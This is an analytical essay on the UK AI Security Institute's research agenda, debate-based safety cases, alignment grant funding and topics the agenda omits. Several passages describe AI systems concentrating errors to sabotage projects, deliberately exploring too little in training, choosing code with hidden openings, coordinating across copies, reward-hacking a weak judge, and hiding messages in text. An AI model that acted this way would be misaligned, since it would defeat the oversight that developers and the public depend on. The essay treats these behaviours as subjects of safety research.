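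If the system can choose where its errors fall, it can get all 100 wrong and make 900 errors elsewhere. Its error rate is still 0.001, so the guarantee holds. Checking won't easily reveal this, because an inspector who looked at 10,000 random answers would expect to find about ten errors whether or not the system chose where to put them, and would see only about one of the 100 answers that matter.

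The AI Security Institute's alignment team acknowledged this problem in its May 2025 post. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, but the worst case for safety is a capable system that controls where they occur. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error and try to ensure that no small number of errors can do much harm.

Suppose the system takes 5,000 actions per run and needs 20 bad ones in a single run to sabotage a project. At an error rate of 0.001, it makes about five errors per run. If they are random and independent, the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. But a million actions is 200 runs, with about 1,000 errors in total. If the system could concentrate those errors in 50 runs, with 20 in each, it could sabotage 50 projects. This is why the data centre has to be reset and each run isolated from the rest. Even that may not be enough,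 since Buhl and colleagues admit that copies of the same system might coordinate without any contact because they reason alike.

The sketch covers only "low-stakes" settings, where it takes many errors to cause a disaster. It acknowledges that the most dangerous future systems will probably not be in such settings. The hope is that a less dangerous system could help with the research needed for the more dangerous ones.

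A guarantee also doesn't cover training that hasn't converged. Resolution, the nonprofit Irving later founded, says that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which all the leading AI systems are. It plans to prove results that depend on assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. The usefulness of those results will depend largely on how close it gets.

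### The alignment team's own list

The alignment team posted thirteen open problems on LessWrong. It did not present them as new, but wrote that the debate sketch had clarified exactly what needed solving and what a researcher could assume. The work can differ greatly from one problem to another.

One subproblem is how to measure exploration hacking, where a model deliberately explores too little during training. A researcher could take two models that have finished training on debate, Alice and Bob, then freeze Alice and train Bob further to beat her. If Alice had been holding back, Bob should be able to find weaknesses in her play, and her reward should fall. If it doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she was playing as well as she could. The test is limited because Bob is usually another copy of the same model and may be holding back as well. The team also wanted people to train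 models that deliberately explore too little, so that others could check whether such tests catch them.

Another entry covers "unexploitable search", the problem of stopping an AI system from exploiting its choice among what may be an enormous number of good answers. Suppose 1,000 programs would do a task equally well, but three of them contain an opening that the system could use later. A system with bad intentions could choose one of the three every time, and checking that the program works would not reveal this. If it had to pick at random, it would choose one of them only 0.3% of the time. The team asked theorists to define precisely what kind of randomness would prevent this, and experimenters to test existing methods for making models vary their answers. Real programming tasks are harder than this example because nobody can list all the good answers and pick one at random.

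One commenter doubted that debate would work but was glad that many of the subproblems on the list would be useful anyway. The commenter sorted them into theorems about particular debate ideas and attempts to make fuzzy notions precise. The commenter thought the list lacked a third kind, research on how an AI system could safely learn such notions when they are too big for anyone to define. The commenter gave systematic human error as an example and asked which errors would not be systematic in a detailed enough model of people.

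A team member agreed that it was important that some of the ideas not depend on debate, and described a way to make human error more manageable. The method assumes that people answer some small fraction of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which. The rules of debate could then test whether the answer would change if the errors were in the worst possible places. If a conclusion rests on 1,000 human judgements and reversing just ten of them could overturn it, the system should report that it is uncertain. This still requires a large assumption about how often people are wrong, though not about which judgements are wrong.

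By a rough count, half of the list would become mostly irrelevant if researchers abandoned debate, including the entries on obfuscated arguments and the details of prover-estimator debate. Exploration hacking and unexploitable search would still matter, because both can arise in almost any method that trains a capable model by reward.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project to fund this kind of research, with more than £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. The fund was large by the field's standards. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which also funds that news site, had spent around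 $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But the fund was much smaller than the £59 million that another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had put into its AI safety programme.

The project arranges its list of questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and encourages readers to go straight to their own field. The institute wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates", so the list is a poor guide to what the institute considers most important overall. Much of the list is still about debate and other kinds of scalable oversight, which the institute attributed to where its staff and collaborators had spent their time.

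It also told applicants that they could look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. This is firm evidence that the institute's staff knew of those lists by the summer of 2025, but not that they had used them for the agenda three months earlier.

The introduction to The Alignment Project's *Learning Theory* treats three of the five problems of 2016 as ways for learning to go wrong. It explains that alignment can break down when conditions change, when the reward is wrong or when human oversight fails. The page divides its questions into "established subproblems" and ones on which the institute knew of no previous work. One question in the second group is whether anyone can put a mathematical limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training as developers train it on other things.

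Several of the established questions come directly from the debate safety case, which the page cites. One is whether there is a way to limit what a system can do in the fraction ε of cases where the guarantee fails. This was a gap in the institute's own argument in May 2025, and by the end of July a learning theorist could apply for up to £1 million to work on it.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced on 19 February 2026 the results of a funding call that drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals and chose 60, or about one application in 13. New partners had joined, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft. Total funding had risen to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if all of it went to the 60 projects.

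The announcement describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing "Scientist AI". One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, in the hope that it will have less reason to deceive anyone.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They are also studying what designers could achieve by choosing what a system remembers and forgets.
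- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model will come out.

None of the three is mainly about debate, although LawZero's pair of models has something in common with it. The project seems to have brought in people from other fields, as the alignment team had hoped, but it also drew on people already close to it. Bengio is on the project's panel of expert advisers and founded LawZero, which the project funds. UK AISI did not explain in its announcement how it had dealt with this overlap.

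In February the institute said that applications for another round would open in the summer, but they did not. By August 2026 the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", according to the Alignment Project's website, though it expected to offer other academic grants. No reason is given on the website. Staff departures may have contributed, because the alignment team had lost several of the people behind the project. Irving founded Resolution with colleagues including Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case. Resolution hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, several times what the Alignment Project had to give away, and its interests include debate and learning theory. Some of the agenda's alignment questions may now be better funded outside the government than inside it.

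### New tests of debate

When the institute published its agenda, there was little evidence that debate worked. Debate had helped judges in some experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mostly disappointing when everyone had the same information. The institute still listed as an open question whether debate measurably improves performance.

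The most informative test since then comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only for measurement. In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge decided. The critic got whatever share of the judge's votes the solver did not win.

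Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell, which is reward hacking much as Amodei and colleagues had described it. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
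|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers used as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between a weak judge and a perfect one. Kenton and colleagues thought it more important that accuracy did not later fall. A developer without an answer key can't see when a model has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

However, the honest side won only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials the critic's arguments grew longer, and it was soon winning on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers think that without some such limit, the critic would probably learn to fool the judge by default. They also report that Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems in 2026 and found that the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.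 It looks as though debate can work, but only after someone has tuned the rules, and a developer without an answer key would find it much harder to tell whether the tuning had succeeded.

This experiment can't settle the question of obfuscated arguments, because its debates had one criticism and at most one reply, while an obfuscated argument causes problems in a long dispute with many parts. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can argue for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines. If so, the problem that worries theorists most may not show up in experiments until models are considerably better at arguing.

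There is some evidence on whether honesty has a natural advantage in debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive (2025)* found that models were most persuasive when they argued for what they appeared to believe, as supporters of debate would hope. But when they argued for the opposite view, their arguments could be more elaborate and of higher quality, so a judge impressed by well-made arguments might favour the wrong side.

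The choice of judge may matter as much as the rules. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)*, from October, has its main result in its title. The result is encouraging for debate as Irving and his co-authors first imagined it, with a person deciding, but it is a problem for the institute's safety case, which needs a simulated human judge because no company could hire enough people to judge every debate in training. It doesn't contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose critic mainly kept a weak AI judge from getting worse as the model learned to exploit it.

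The October study also tested panels of judges, varying the number of judges, how much they differed and how their votes were combined. It credits the idea to earlier suggestions by Irving and the institute, so someone outside the institute has worked on at least one of its questions.

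## Questions the agenda leaves out

The word "interpretability" appears only twice in the institute's 2025 agenda, yet three of the institute's teams planned to look inside AI models to see what they were doing. The absence of a term is therefore weak evidence that the agenda leaves out the subject, and anyone who suspects an omission has to read the whole text for related work under another name.

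A subject may be missing from the agenda because the institute is keeping its work secret, ministers have ruled the subject out, another public body is responsible for it, or the institute is paying outsiders to study it without listing it as a priority. In the table, "simply absent" means that neither the institute's published plans nor ministers' statements from the time explain the omission.

| Subject | Nearest thing in the agenda | Kind of absence in May 2025 | Evidence |
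|---|---|---|---|
| **Details of dual-use science** | A one-sentence definition | Withheld for secrecy | The institute's own footnote |
| **Bias and fairness** | Whether AI deceives some groups more easily | Outside the remit, and partly handled elsewhere | Ministers' statements: strong on the remit, weak on the rest |
| **Interpretability as a field** | Four uses of it as a tool | Reframed, with grants on offer for some of it | The agenda and the March 2025 post |
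| **Agent foundations** | Theory about training and debate | Simply absent | No stated reason |
| **Specifying human values** | One mention of "human values" | Simply absent | Indirect: the alignment team thought honesty was easier |
| **Verifying agreements** | Shared standards for AI safety | Simply absent | In the 2023 plans, then gone without explanation |
| **Competition between developers** | The cost of safeguards | Simply absent | No stated reason |
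| **Concentration of power** | Manipulation for commercial or political ends | Simply absent | No stated reason |
| **Welfare of AI systems** | A survey on whether chatbots should express emotions | Simply absent | No stated reason |

### Bias and the government's reply

The institute did some work on bias before ministers ruled it out. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute warns of LLM dangers*, the institute's staff repeated earlier research on image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotypes. A request for "a poor white person" often produced pictures of mostly non-white people.

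The renaming in February 2025 therefore disappointed people who had expected more of this. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent London research body, pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI, a shrewd argument because the government wanted people to use more AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He worried that if the government lost interest in what data goes into AI models, the biggest internet companies would decide that by themselves.

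In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, welcomed the prospect of more work on the security risks of AI in defence. But she feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluations kept separate from industry partnerships. The UK government had announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, in the same press release as the institute's new name.

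The government replied ten days after the renaming. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that his department dealt with bias "in other places". Kyle (2025) made the same case in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, and added that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly been increasing for 18 months. In both documents, he named two of the other places: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

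The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the competition's funding at just over £465,000 for four projects, about 0.7% of the £66 million a year that the institute had in 2026. The competition ended in March 2025, before the institute published its agenda.

Later answers relied more on existing law. In a July reply, the minister Clark (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) described the competition as "recently concluded" and promised to keep talking to developers. In November, another minister, Narayan (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*), pointed to data protection, competition and equality law and the regulators that enforce them. Narayan also told MPs that such laws prevent AI from discriminating over jobs or credit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Kanishka Narayan*. Sarah Russell, an MP and equality lawyer, replied that she knew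 of no British cases about the kind of bias she had in mind.

A lack of cases could mean that the law deters discrimination, or that victims can't detect it. One of the four funded projects makes the second explanation look more likely. Coefficient Systems used a language model to write eight CVs for each of four jobs, identical except for the names. It then asked other models to rank the applicants, and repeated this 200 times per job for each model. The models showed racial and gender bias, but not always in the same direction. One tended to favour women for a job in human resources and men for a job in software engineering. A rejected applicant sees only one result and can't run this experiment.

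The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says all four projects found some bias. This somewhat overstates the findings of the Alan Turing Institute, which tested a model that rates the mood of financial news. It found no significant gap between the Global North and the Global South, although the model was inconsistent in other ways. A project at King's College London found more serious problems in a hospital model that predicts cardiac arrest. The model did worse for patients with short medical records.

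There is therefore strong evidence that ministers had put bias outside the institute's remit, but much weaker evidence that anyone else had taken over the work, since the main programme Kyle named had a month left. RAI UK, a research programme on responsible AI, has also awarded grants for work that includes a study of AI and the gender pay gap, but a research grant does not give its holders the institute's access to unreleased models.

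The institute did not propose to test whether an AI system treats one group worse than another, though fairness could have fitted into the work of two teams. The societal resilience team planned to concentrate on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they can't control or consent to, which would include job applicants whose CVs are screened by AI software. The human influence team wanted to know whether some groups of people are easier for AI to deceive.

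### Were safety and ethics already separate?

The ministers' statements suggest that the omission was a political decision, but an institute full of AI safety researchers might have neglected fairness without being told to, because AI safety and AI ethics researchers have tended to work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

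The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias". A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with at least 90% of them.

This left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

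The study's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If specialists had chosen co-authors without regard to field, it would have been about 50%.

However, the 83.1% probably leaves out the 51% of authors on the map who had published on both subjects. For every 100 links between safety specialists and ethics specialists, the rates for the two fields imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within a field. This calculation reproduces the figure without counting any links to authors who worked on both subjects. The figure is good evidence that specialists in one field seldom wrote with specialists in the other, but many researchers had already worked in both.

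Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, these shares fell only to 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have many co-authors, and has little to do with the divide between the fields.

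The results for distance are mixed too. 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

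So the divide is real but milder than the headline figure suggests. The divide could be wider outside the conferences, since the study leaves out company reports and preprints (papers posted before peer review), where much AI safety work appears.

The divide alone does not explain the omission. Bias still appeared on the 2024 list by Anwar and colleagues, which was mostly about safety, and on the government's first list of things for the institute to test. The most likely explanation is that ministers decided to leave bias out and the divide made this easier, because few people at the institute would have built their careers on fairness. Co-authorship records can't show what the institute would have done if ministers had said nothing.

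### Interpretability, agent foundations and human values

In the agenda, interpretability is a tool that several teams share. The autonomous systems team wanted to use linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to catch models that deceive their testers. The control team wanted to use probes to help monitor AI agents as they work. The alignment team wanted to use interpretability to find situations that would make a model behave maliciously and to check that a model had explored enough during training.

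The agenda has no programme aimed at understanding neural networks for its own sake. It omits the question that Anwar and colleagues put first, which is how language models learn from their prompts. The AI Security Institute's alignment team gave a partial explanation the day after the agenda came out. It wrote that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's inner workings piece by piece, was popular, but it was unclear whether it would scale well enough for advanced models.

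In March, the AI Security Institute listed "interpretability for worst-case guarantees" among the research it was excited to fund. This research was aimed at the danger that an AI system could choose where its errors fall. It is the best example of a subject that the institute offered to fund but did not give its own heading in the May agenda, although the offer does not show that anyone received a grant.

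Grants are weaker evidence of the AI Security Institute's interest in the other omitted questions. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, welcomed proposals on "other innovative topics" besides its listed priorities. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes another programme, which made 20 awards for research on protecting critical infrastructure and the systems that society depends on. Almost any subject in the table could fit under one scheme or the other, so the schemes do not show that the institute cared about a particular one.

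The agenda does not include agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners that MIRI promoted. The alignment team planned a lot of mathematics, but it wanted theorems about training methods. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to give probabilities to claims that are already true or false but that it lacks the computing power to check, which is close to MIRI's problem of betting on a distant digit of pi. Neither the agenda nor the alignment team's post mentions this similarity, so it is not evidence of influence.

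The agenda has almost as little on what human values are and whose should count. The institute wrote that autonomous systems might need to be "aligned sufficiently with human values", but it planned no work on how to choose or describe those values. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that the institute might build platforms for the public to contribute to how companies train models. The 2025 agenda does not include this idea.

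The alignment team's decision to start with honesty probably explains the gap. The team thought honesty was "relatively easy to be precise about", and that people could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm. If a city asks an AI system to redesign its bus routes, for example, an honest system would report that the new plan leaves 2,000 pensioners without a bus, but it would not tell the city whether faster journeys for everyone else were worth it. Defining honesty is also one of the team's thirteen open problems, since debate rewards correct answers and a system can honestly believe something false.

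### Verification, competition and power

Reuel and colleagues named institutes like this one when they recommended work on technical AI governance, and the agenda includes some of it, such as making evaluations reliable, preventing the theft of models and making open models harder to misuse. It omits most of the verification problems they list, including how to check where a chip is. The alignment team's asymptotic guarantees would prove properties of a model, but they are not designed for an inspector who distrusts the developer.

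The 2025 agenda leaves out verification, though in 2023 the department suggested that the institute might develop ways to check that companies were complying with AI rules, in Britain or abroad. The institute relied on voluntary cooperation, so it perhaps had little to verify in 2025. But such tools may take years to build, and governments are less likely to sign an agreement if they can't tell whether the other side is keeping it. The institute did intend to bring companies and other countries together around shared standards, but without verification those standards depend on trust.

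Secrecy may explain the omission, because locating other countries' chips sounds like intelligence work, but there is no direct evidence for this. The agenda also contains no evidence that the institute left the subject to the research agency ARIA. It names the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners, but never mentions ARIA. The institute did work with ARIA soon afterwards. The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* lists ARIA among the partners in the fund that the institute launched that summer.

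The agenda addresses competition between developers only indirectly. The institute observed that AI companies had only minimal control measures in place, and asked whether these would be enough for more capable systems. It did not ask whether a company that did more would fall behind its rivals, a problem Dafoe raised in 2018. The safeguards team did plan to measure how much protective measures cost and how much they annoy users. This could still help, because a company under pressure is more likely to keep a cheap safeguard than an expensive one.

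In 2023 the department also suggested that the institute act as a trusted intermediary between competing companies, because competition law and trade secrets can stop them from sharing safety information. The 2025 agenda gives the institute the more modest role of sharing its findings and good practice with developers, and includes no plan to study how rivalry affects them.

Concentration of power has disappeared more completely. In her foreword to the 2023 paper, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". In the agenda, the danger nearly always comes from somebody misusing a model or from the model itself. The control team, for example, worried about "rogue internal deployments", in which an AI system runs inside a company without permission, but did not consider company leaders who give permission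 and use the system to gain power. The human influence team came closest by studying AI that subtly manipulates users for commercial or political ends, because a chatbot's owner could use it that way. No minister said that concentration of power was outside the institute's remit.

The welfare of AI systems is different because the best-known safety lists also left it out. It was not one of the five problems of 2016, the 12 of 2021 or the 18 challenges of 2024. Roytburg and Miller count the moral status of AI as ethics, so, like fairness, it may have been treated as a question of ethics rather than safety. The institute did ask more than a thousand people about humanlike chatbots, and most British respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions, but the survey was about what is good for users. The institute's staff probably did not think of the question of whether an AI system could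 be harmed as part of their job, and nobody there appears to have hidden or delegated it.

### How narrow should the agenda be?

A narrow agenda makes sense if the institute spends its time on research that nobody else can do. The department argued in 2023 that only governments could test AI for risks to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The CV experiment required no such knowledge, and a small company could do it with part of a £465,000 grant.

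The results of that experiment also support testing bias where people use AI, as the government prefers. If a model favours women for one job and men for another, an employer would learn very little from a single bias score. The tester also has to choose a definition of fairness. The Open University, which ran another of the four projects, used two definitions for software that predicts how students will do. One compares how often the software makes a given prediction for each group. The other compares how often it correctly identifies the students to whom that prediction should apply. If one group has more students in difficulty, perfectly accurate software would pass the second test and fail the first. Choosing between such definitions for every leading AI model would require a political judgement, which Kyle did not want the institute's scientists to make.

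Roytburg and Miller describe a more general version of this complaint as the "scoping argument": engineers can't easily turn a call for justice into a change to a model. They contrast it with the "distraction argument", that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The institute's budget is larger than the Fairness Innovation Challenge's, which gives the second argument some force. But it supports spending more on fairness somewhere, not necessarily at the institute.

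The institute's access to unreleased models is a better reason to involve it. Narayan told Parliament in November 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models. When its staff are already testing an unreleased model, asking it a few thousand questions about CVs would add little to the cost, and outsiders can't ask those questions until the model is on sale. The institute could report the results under several definitions of fairness and let regulators decide which one matters. This would also answer part of the criticism from Birtwistle, who said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms (quoted in Meyer, 2025).

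The defence of a narrow agenda is weakest for verification, which means checking whether a foreign developer is keeping an agreement about dangerous AI. Verification is a matter of national security, it concerns the most advanced systems, and a university could hardly do it without a government's help. It therefore fits all three of the institute's criteria better than a question the agenda does include, whether people benefit from a chatbot's advice about their relationships.

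## Why a government institute's agenda takes a different form

The 2025 agenda differs from most open-problem lists in form as well as content. The institute groups its research by potential harm, while most of the lists group theirs by technical obstacle. The agenda describes teams and their methods, whereas a list would set out questions for anyone to work on. It also cites almost nothing, and the institute deliberately withholds parts of its work.

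The agenda is also partly a job advertisement. The AI Security Institute writes in the introduction that the document covers "hiring priorities", and links to its vacancies at the end. It reports that one of its AI agents ranked third among general agents on a well-known programming test, and describes its in-house jailbreaking experts as "world-leading". These details might help the institute recruit good engineers on government salaries, though they don't help anyone solve a research problem.

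### Security and secrecy

The institute's national-security remit explains some of its choice of subjects, since a threat to national security is one of its criteria for choosing them. In a job advertisement for a new team on the risks of AI agents, AISI also promised "expertise only available within government", especially from the national security community. People who defend a country tend to think about attackers and targets, so it would be natural for them to sort research by harm.

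The institute describes all its published research areas in much the same way, including those far from national security. The entry on human influence, which includes a plan to study chatbots' advice on relationships, has the same headings as the entry on cyber-attacks.

Secrecy explains only part of the agenda's form. It clearly accounts for the missing entry on dual-use science, but cyber-attacks are also a sensitive subject, and the cyber entry is one of the fullest. Secrecy also does not explain why the agenda has so few citations, because citing a published paper on jailbreaks would reveal very little.

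### Ministers, taxpayers and companies

The institute's audience in government better explains why its agenda is sorted by harm. The National Cyber Security Centre deals with hacking and the Home Office with crime, so officials can go straight to the part that concerns them. The institute doesn't give this reason, but a comparison with Google DeepMind makes it more plausible.

Like the institute, DeepMind sorts by kind of risk, but it draws the categories differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its categories on "abstract structural features", such as who has bad intentions, rather than on concrete domains such as cyber-attacks, in order to group risks that have similar remedies. A hacker and a fraudster both count as misuse because the same monitoring and access restrictions could stop either of them. The institute puts them under separate teams, which makes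 more sense if different officials have to respond.

The two organisations also differ in which risks they cover. DeepMind's researchers set structural risks aside, partly because an AI developer would find them hard to address without new norms or institutions. The institute gave some of these risks to its societal resilience team. Each choice fits what the organisation can do, since a government is better placed to create institutions.

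However, ministers can't have been the only intended readers. The headings suit officials, but many of the bullet points suit the researchers the institute hoped to hire. For example, the autonomous systems team planned "Schelling game and steganography evaluations", and the institute didn't explain either term. These evaluations test whether AI systems can coordinate without talking to each other and whether they can hide messages in ordinary text.

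The need to justify public money shows mostly in the introduction, where the institute connects its work to economic growth and better public services. Ministers made the same connection when they launched the institute's Challenge Fund in March 2025. The UK government's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, argues that security research will increase public trust in AI, that people and businesses will then use it more, and that the economy will grow. It offers no evidence for these steps. The first is doubtful, since good research might find that an AI system deserves less trust.

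A publicly funded document can still be organised much like a community list. *The Alignment Project*, a page on the UK government's grants website, cites medical breakthroughs and "solving the global housing crisis" among the reasons for spending £15 million, then sets out two research questions.

The institute wrote in its agenda that developers had only minimal control measures in place. It also planned to test whether AI systems could attack a developer's own infrastructure and steal model weights. It would probably have left both out if it had been mainly worried about offending AI companies. Its dependence on those companies might still have made it reluctant to criticise them, which would help to explain why the agenda has nothing on the rivalry between developers.

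The institute's work depends on the companies' release schedules, even where those schedules don't influence its research questions. Its elicitation team has to adapt its methods "at pace" to each new model because time for testing before release is limited.

### Government documents that look like community lists

Being part of a government can't be the whole explanation, because the institute has also published lists of questions. These include the Alignment Project's research areas and an earlier list from the institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which funded research on protecting society from AI's wider effects.

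*Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), which went to applicants that October, lists 17 questions under five numbered topics, followed by ideas for ten sectors, from education to transport. It cites ten works by author and year, while the much longer 2025 agenda cites two. It defines its scope with an example in which training a model to give more accurate answers would be out of scope, but helping people to recognise trustworthy content when AI answers are often unreliable would be in scope.

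Some of its questions do not appear in the agenda that the institute published seven months later. Applicants could study how market structure affects the risks from advanced AI, or how "existing power dynamics" shape people's reliance on it. The section on emergency services mentions AI reinforcing social biases, and the one on transport asks about biased planning systems. The institute's staff had clearly thought of these subjects, so ignorance can't explain their absence from the agenda. The ministers' decision in February 2025 is enough to explain the omission of bias. Market structure and power may be missing simply because it was easier to invite other people's proposals than to assign a team.

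Other governments have used the list form too. In July 2025 Australia and Canada published a research agenda on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video made by AI (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, 2025). It names Britain and six other countries or bodies as supporters. The agenda has four priority areas, each with subtopics. The first two areas are questions, one about safeguards against harmful output and the other about ways to show where content came from.

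The questions are specific enough for a researcher to start on. For example, one is whether a watermark that identifies a picture as AI-generated should also record later edits, and whether it could do so without revealing who made them. The governments wrote that their list was "neither exhaustive nor ranked by importance" and that it did not bind any of them. They couldn't have written it as a plan for named teams, because each government decides for itself what its staff will do.

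| Document | Publisher | Who would do most of the work | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The 2025 agenda** | Government institute | Its own teams | Harms, measurement and remedies |
| **DeepMind's 2025 paper** | Company | Its own researchers | Kinds of risk and their remedies |
| **Anthropic's 2025 list** | Company | Outsiders | Technical problems, often with a question |
| **Systemic grant examples** | Government institute | Grant holders | Numbered questions and sectors |
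| **Alignment Project research areas** | Government institute | Grant holders | Questions by academic discipline |
| **Synthetic content agenda** | Several governments | Researchers in and outside government | Research areas with subtopics |

The form seems to depend more on who will do the research than on who publishes the document. Organisations describe risks and plans when their own staff will do the research, and list problems when they want outsiders to do it. Six documents are too few to prove this. DeepMind's paper is a plan with plenty of citations, so the agenda may have few citations more because it is a web page for a mixed audience than because it is a plan.

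The alignment team's post of 7 May 2025 is the best test of whether the agenda's form comes from its being a government document, because the post appeared in the same week and covered the same research. In it, the AI Security Institute wrote that it expected to turn many of the gaps in current methods into "well-defined subproblems within existing fields". The agenda's alignment entry mentions such subproblems, but only the post lists them. Since the same government institute published both, its government status alone does not explain this difference.

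### What the institute paid outsiders to do

The grant schemes also show which work the institute was willing to hand over. It started the systemic grants with £4 million and planned to increase this to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) includes the question "How will the grants benefit the UK?" and answers that they would encourage more safety research and help Britain take a leading role in the technology. No one had to show that the questions on the community's lists would benefit a particular country.

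Over 150 external reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the awards can't have exceeded the initial £4 million.

The winning projects cover many more subjects than the agenda. The AI Security Institute funded a study of how automation affects workers' skills, training for union members on AI risks, and protection against AI systems that can work out where someone took a photograph. The institute presented an Oxford project on how AI should make hard choices as possible progress in decision theory, which is closer to MIRI's agent foundations than most of the agenda is.

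The Challenge Fund had £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and resilience. The first three became the agenda's solution areas two months later. The institute was therefore mainly paying outsiders to work on remedies, while its own staff did most of the testing for dangerous abilities, which often requires access that outsiders lack.

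According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition keeps taxpayers from paying for work a university would have done anyway. It also gives applicants a reason to avoid popular problems, even important ones, since someone else may already be funding them.

The fund received more than a hundred applications in the first three months. In June 2025 AISI revised the fund's list of priorities to match the new agenda more closely. Here the institute had its own plan first and then turned parts of it into problems for other people to work on. The alignment team did much the same with its safety case for debate.

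### Seventeen days without early access

The agenda assumes that AI companies will let the institute test their models before release. In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold that access until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quoted a shorter justification, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

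The companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic then limited the institute's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kommersant also reported that Donald Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

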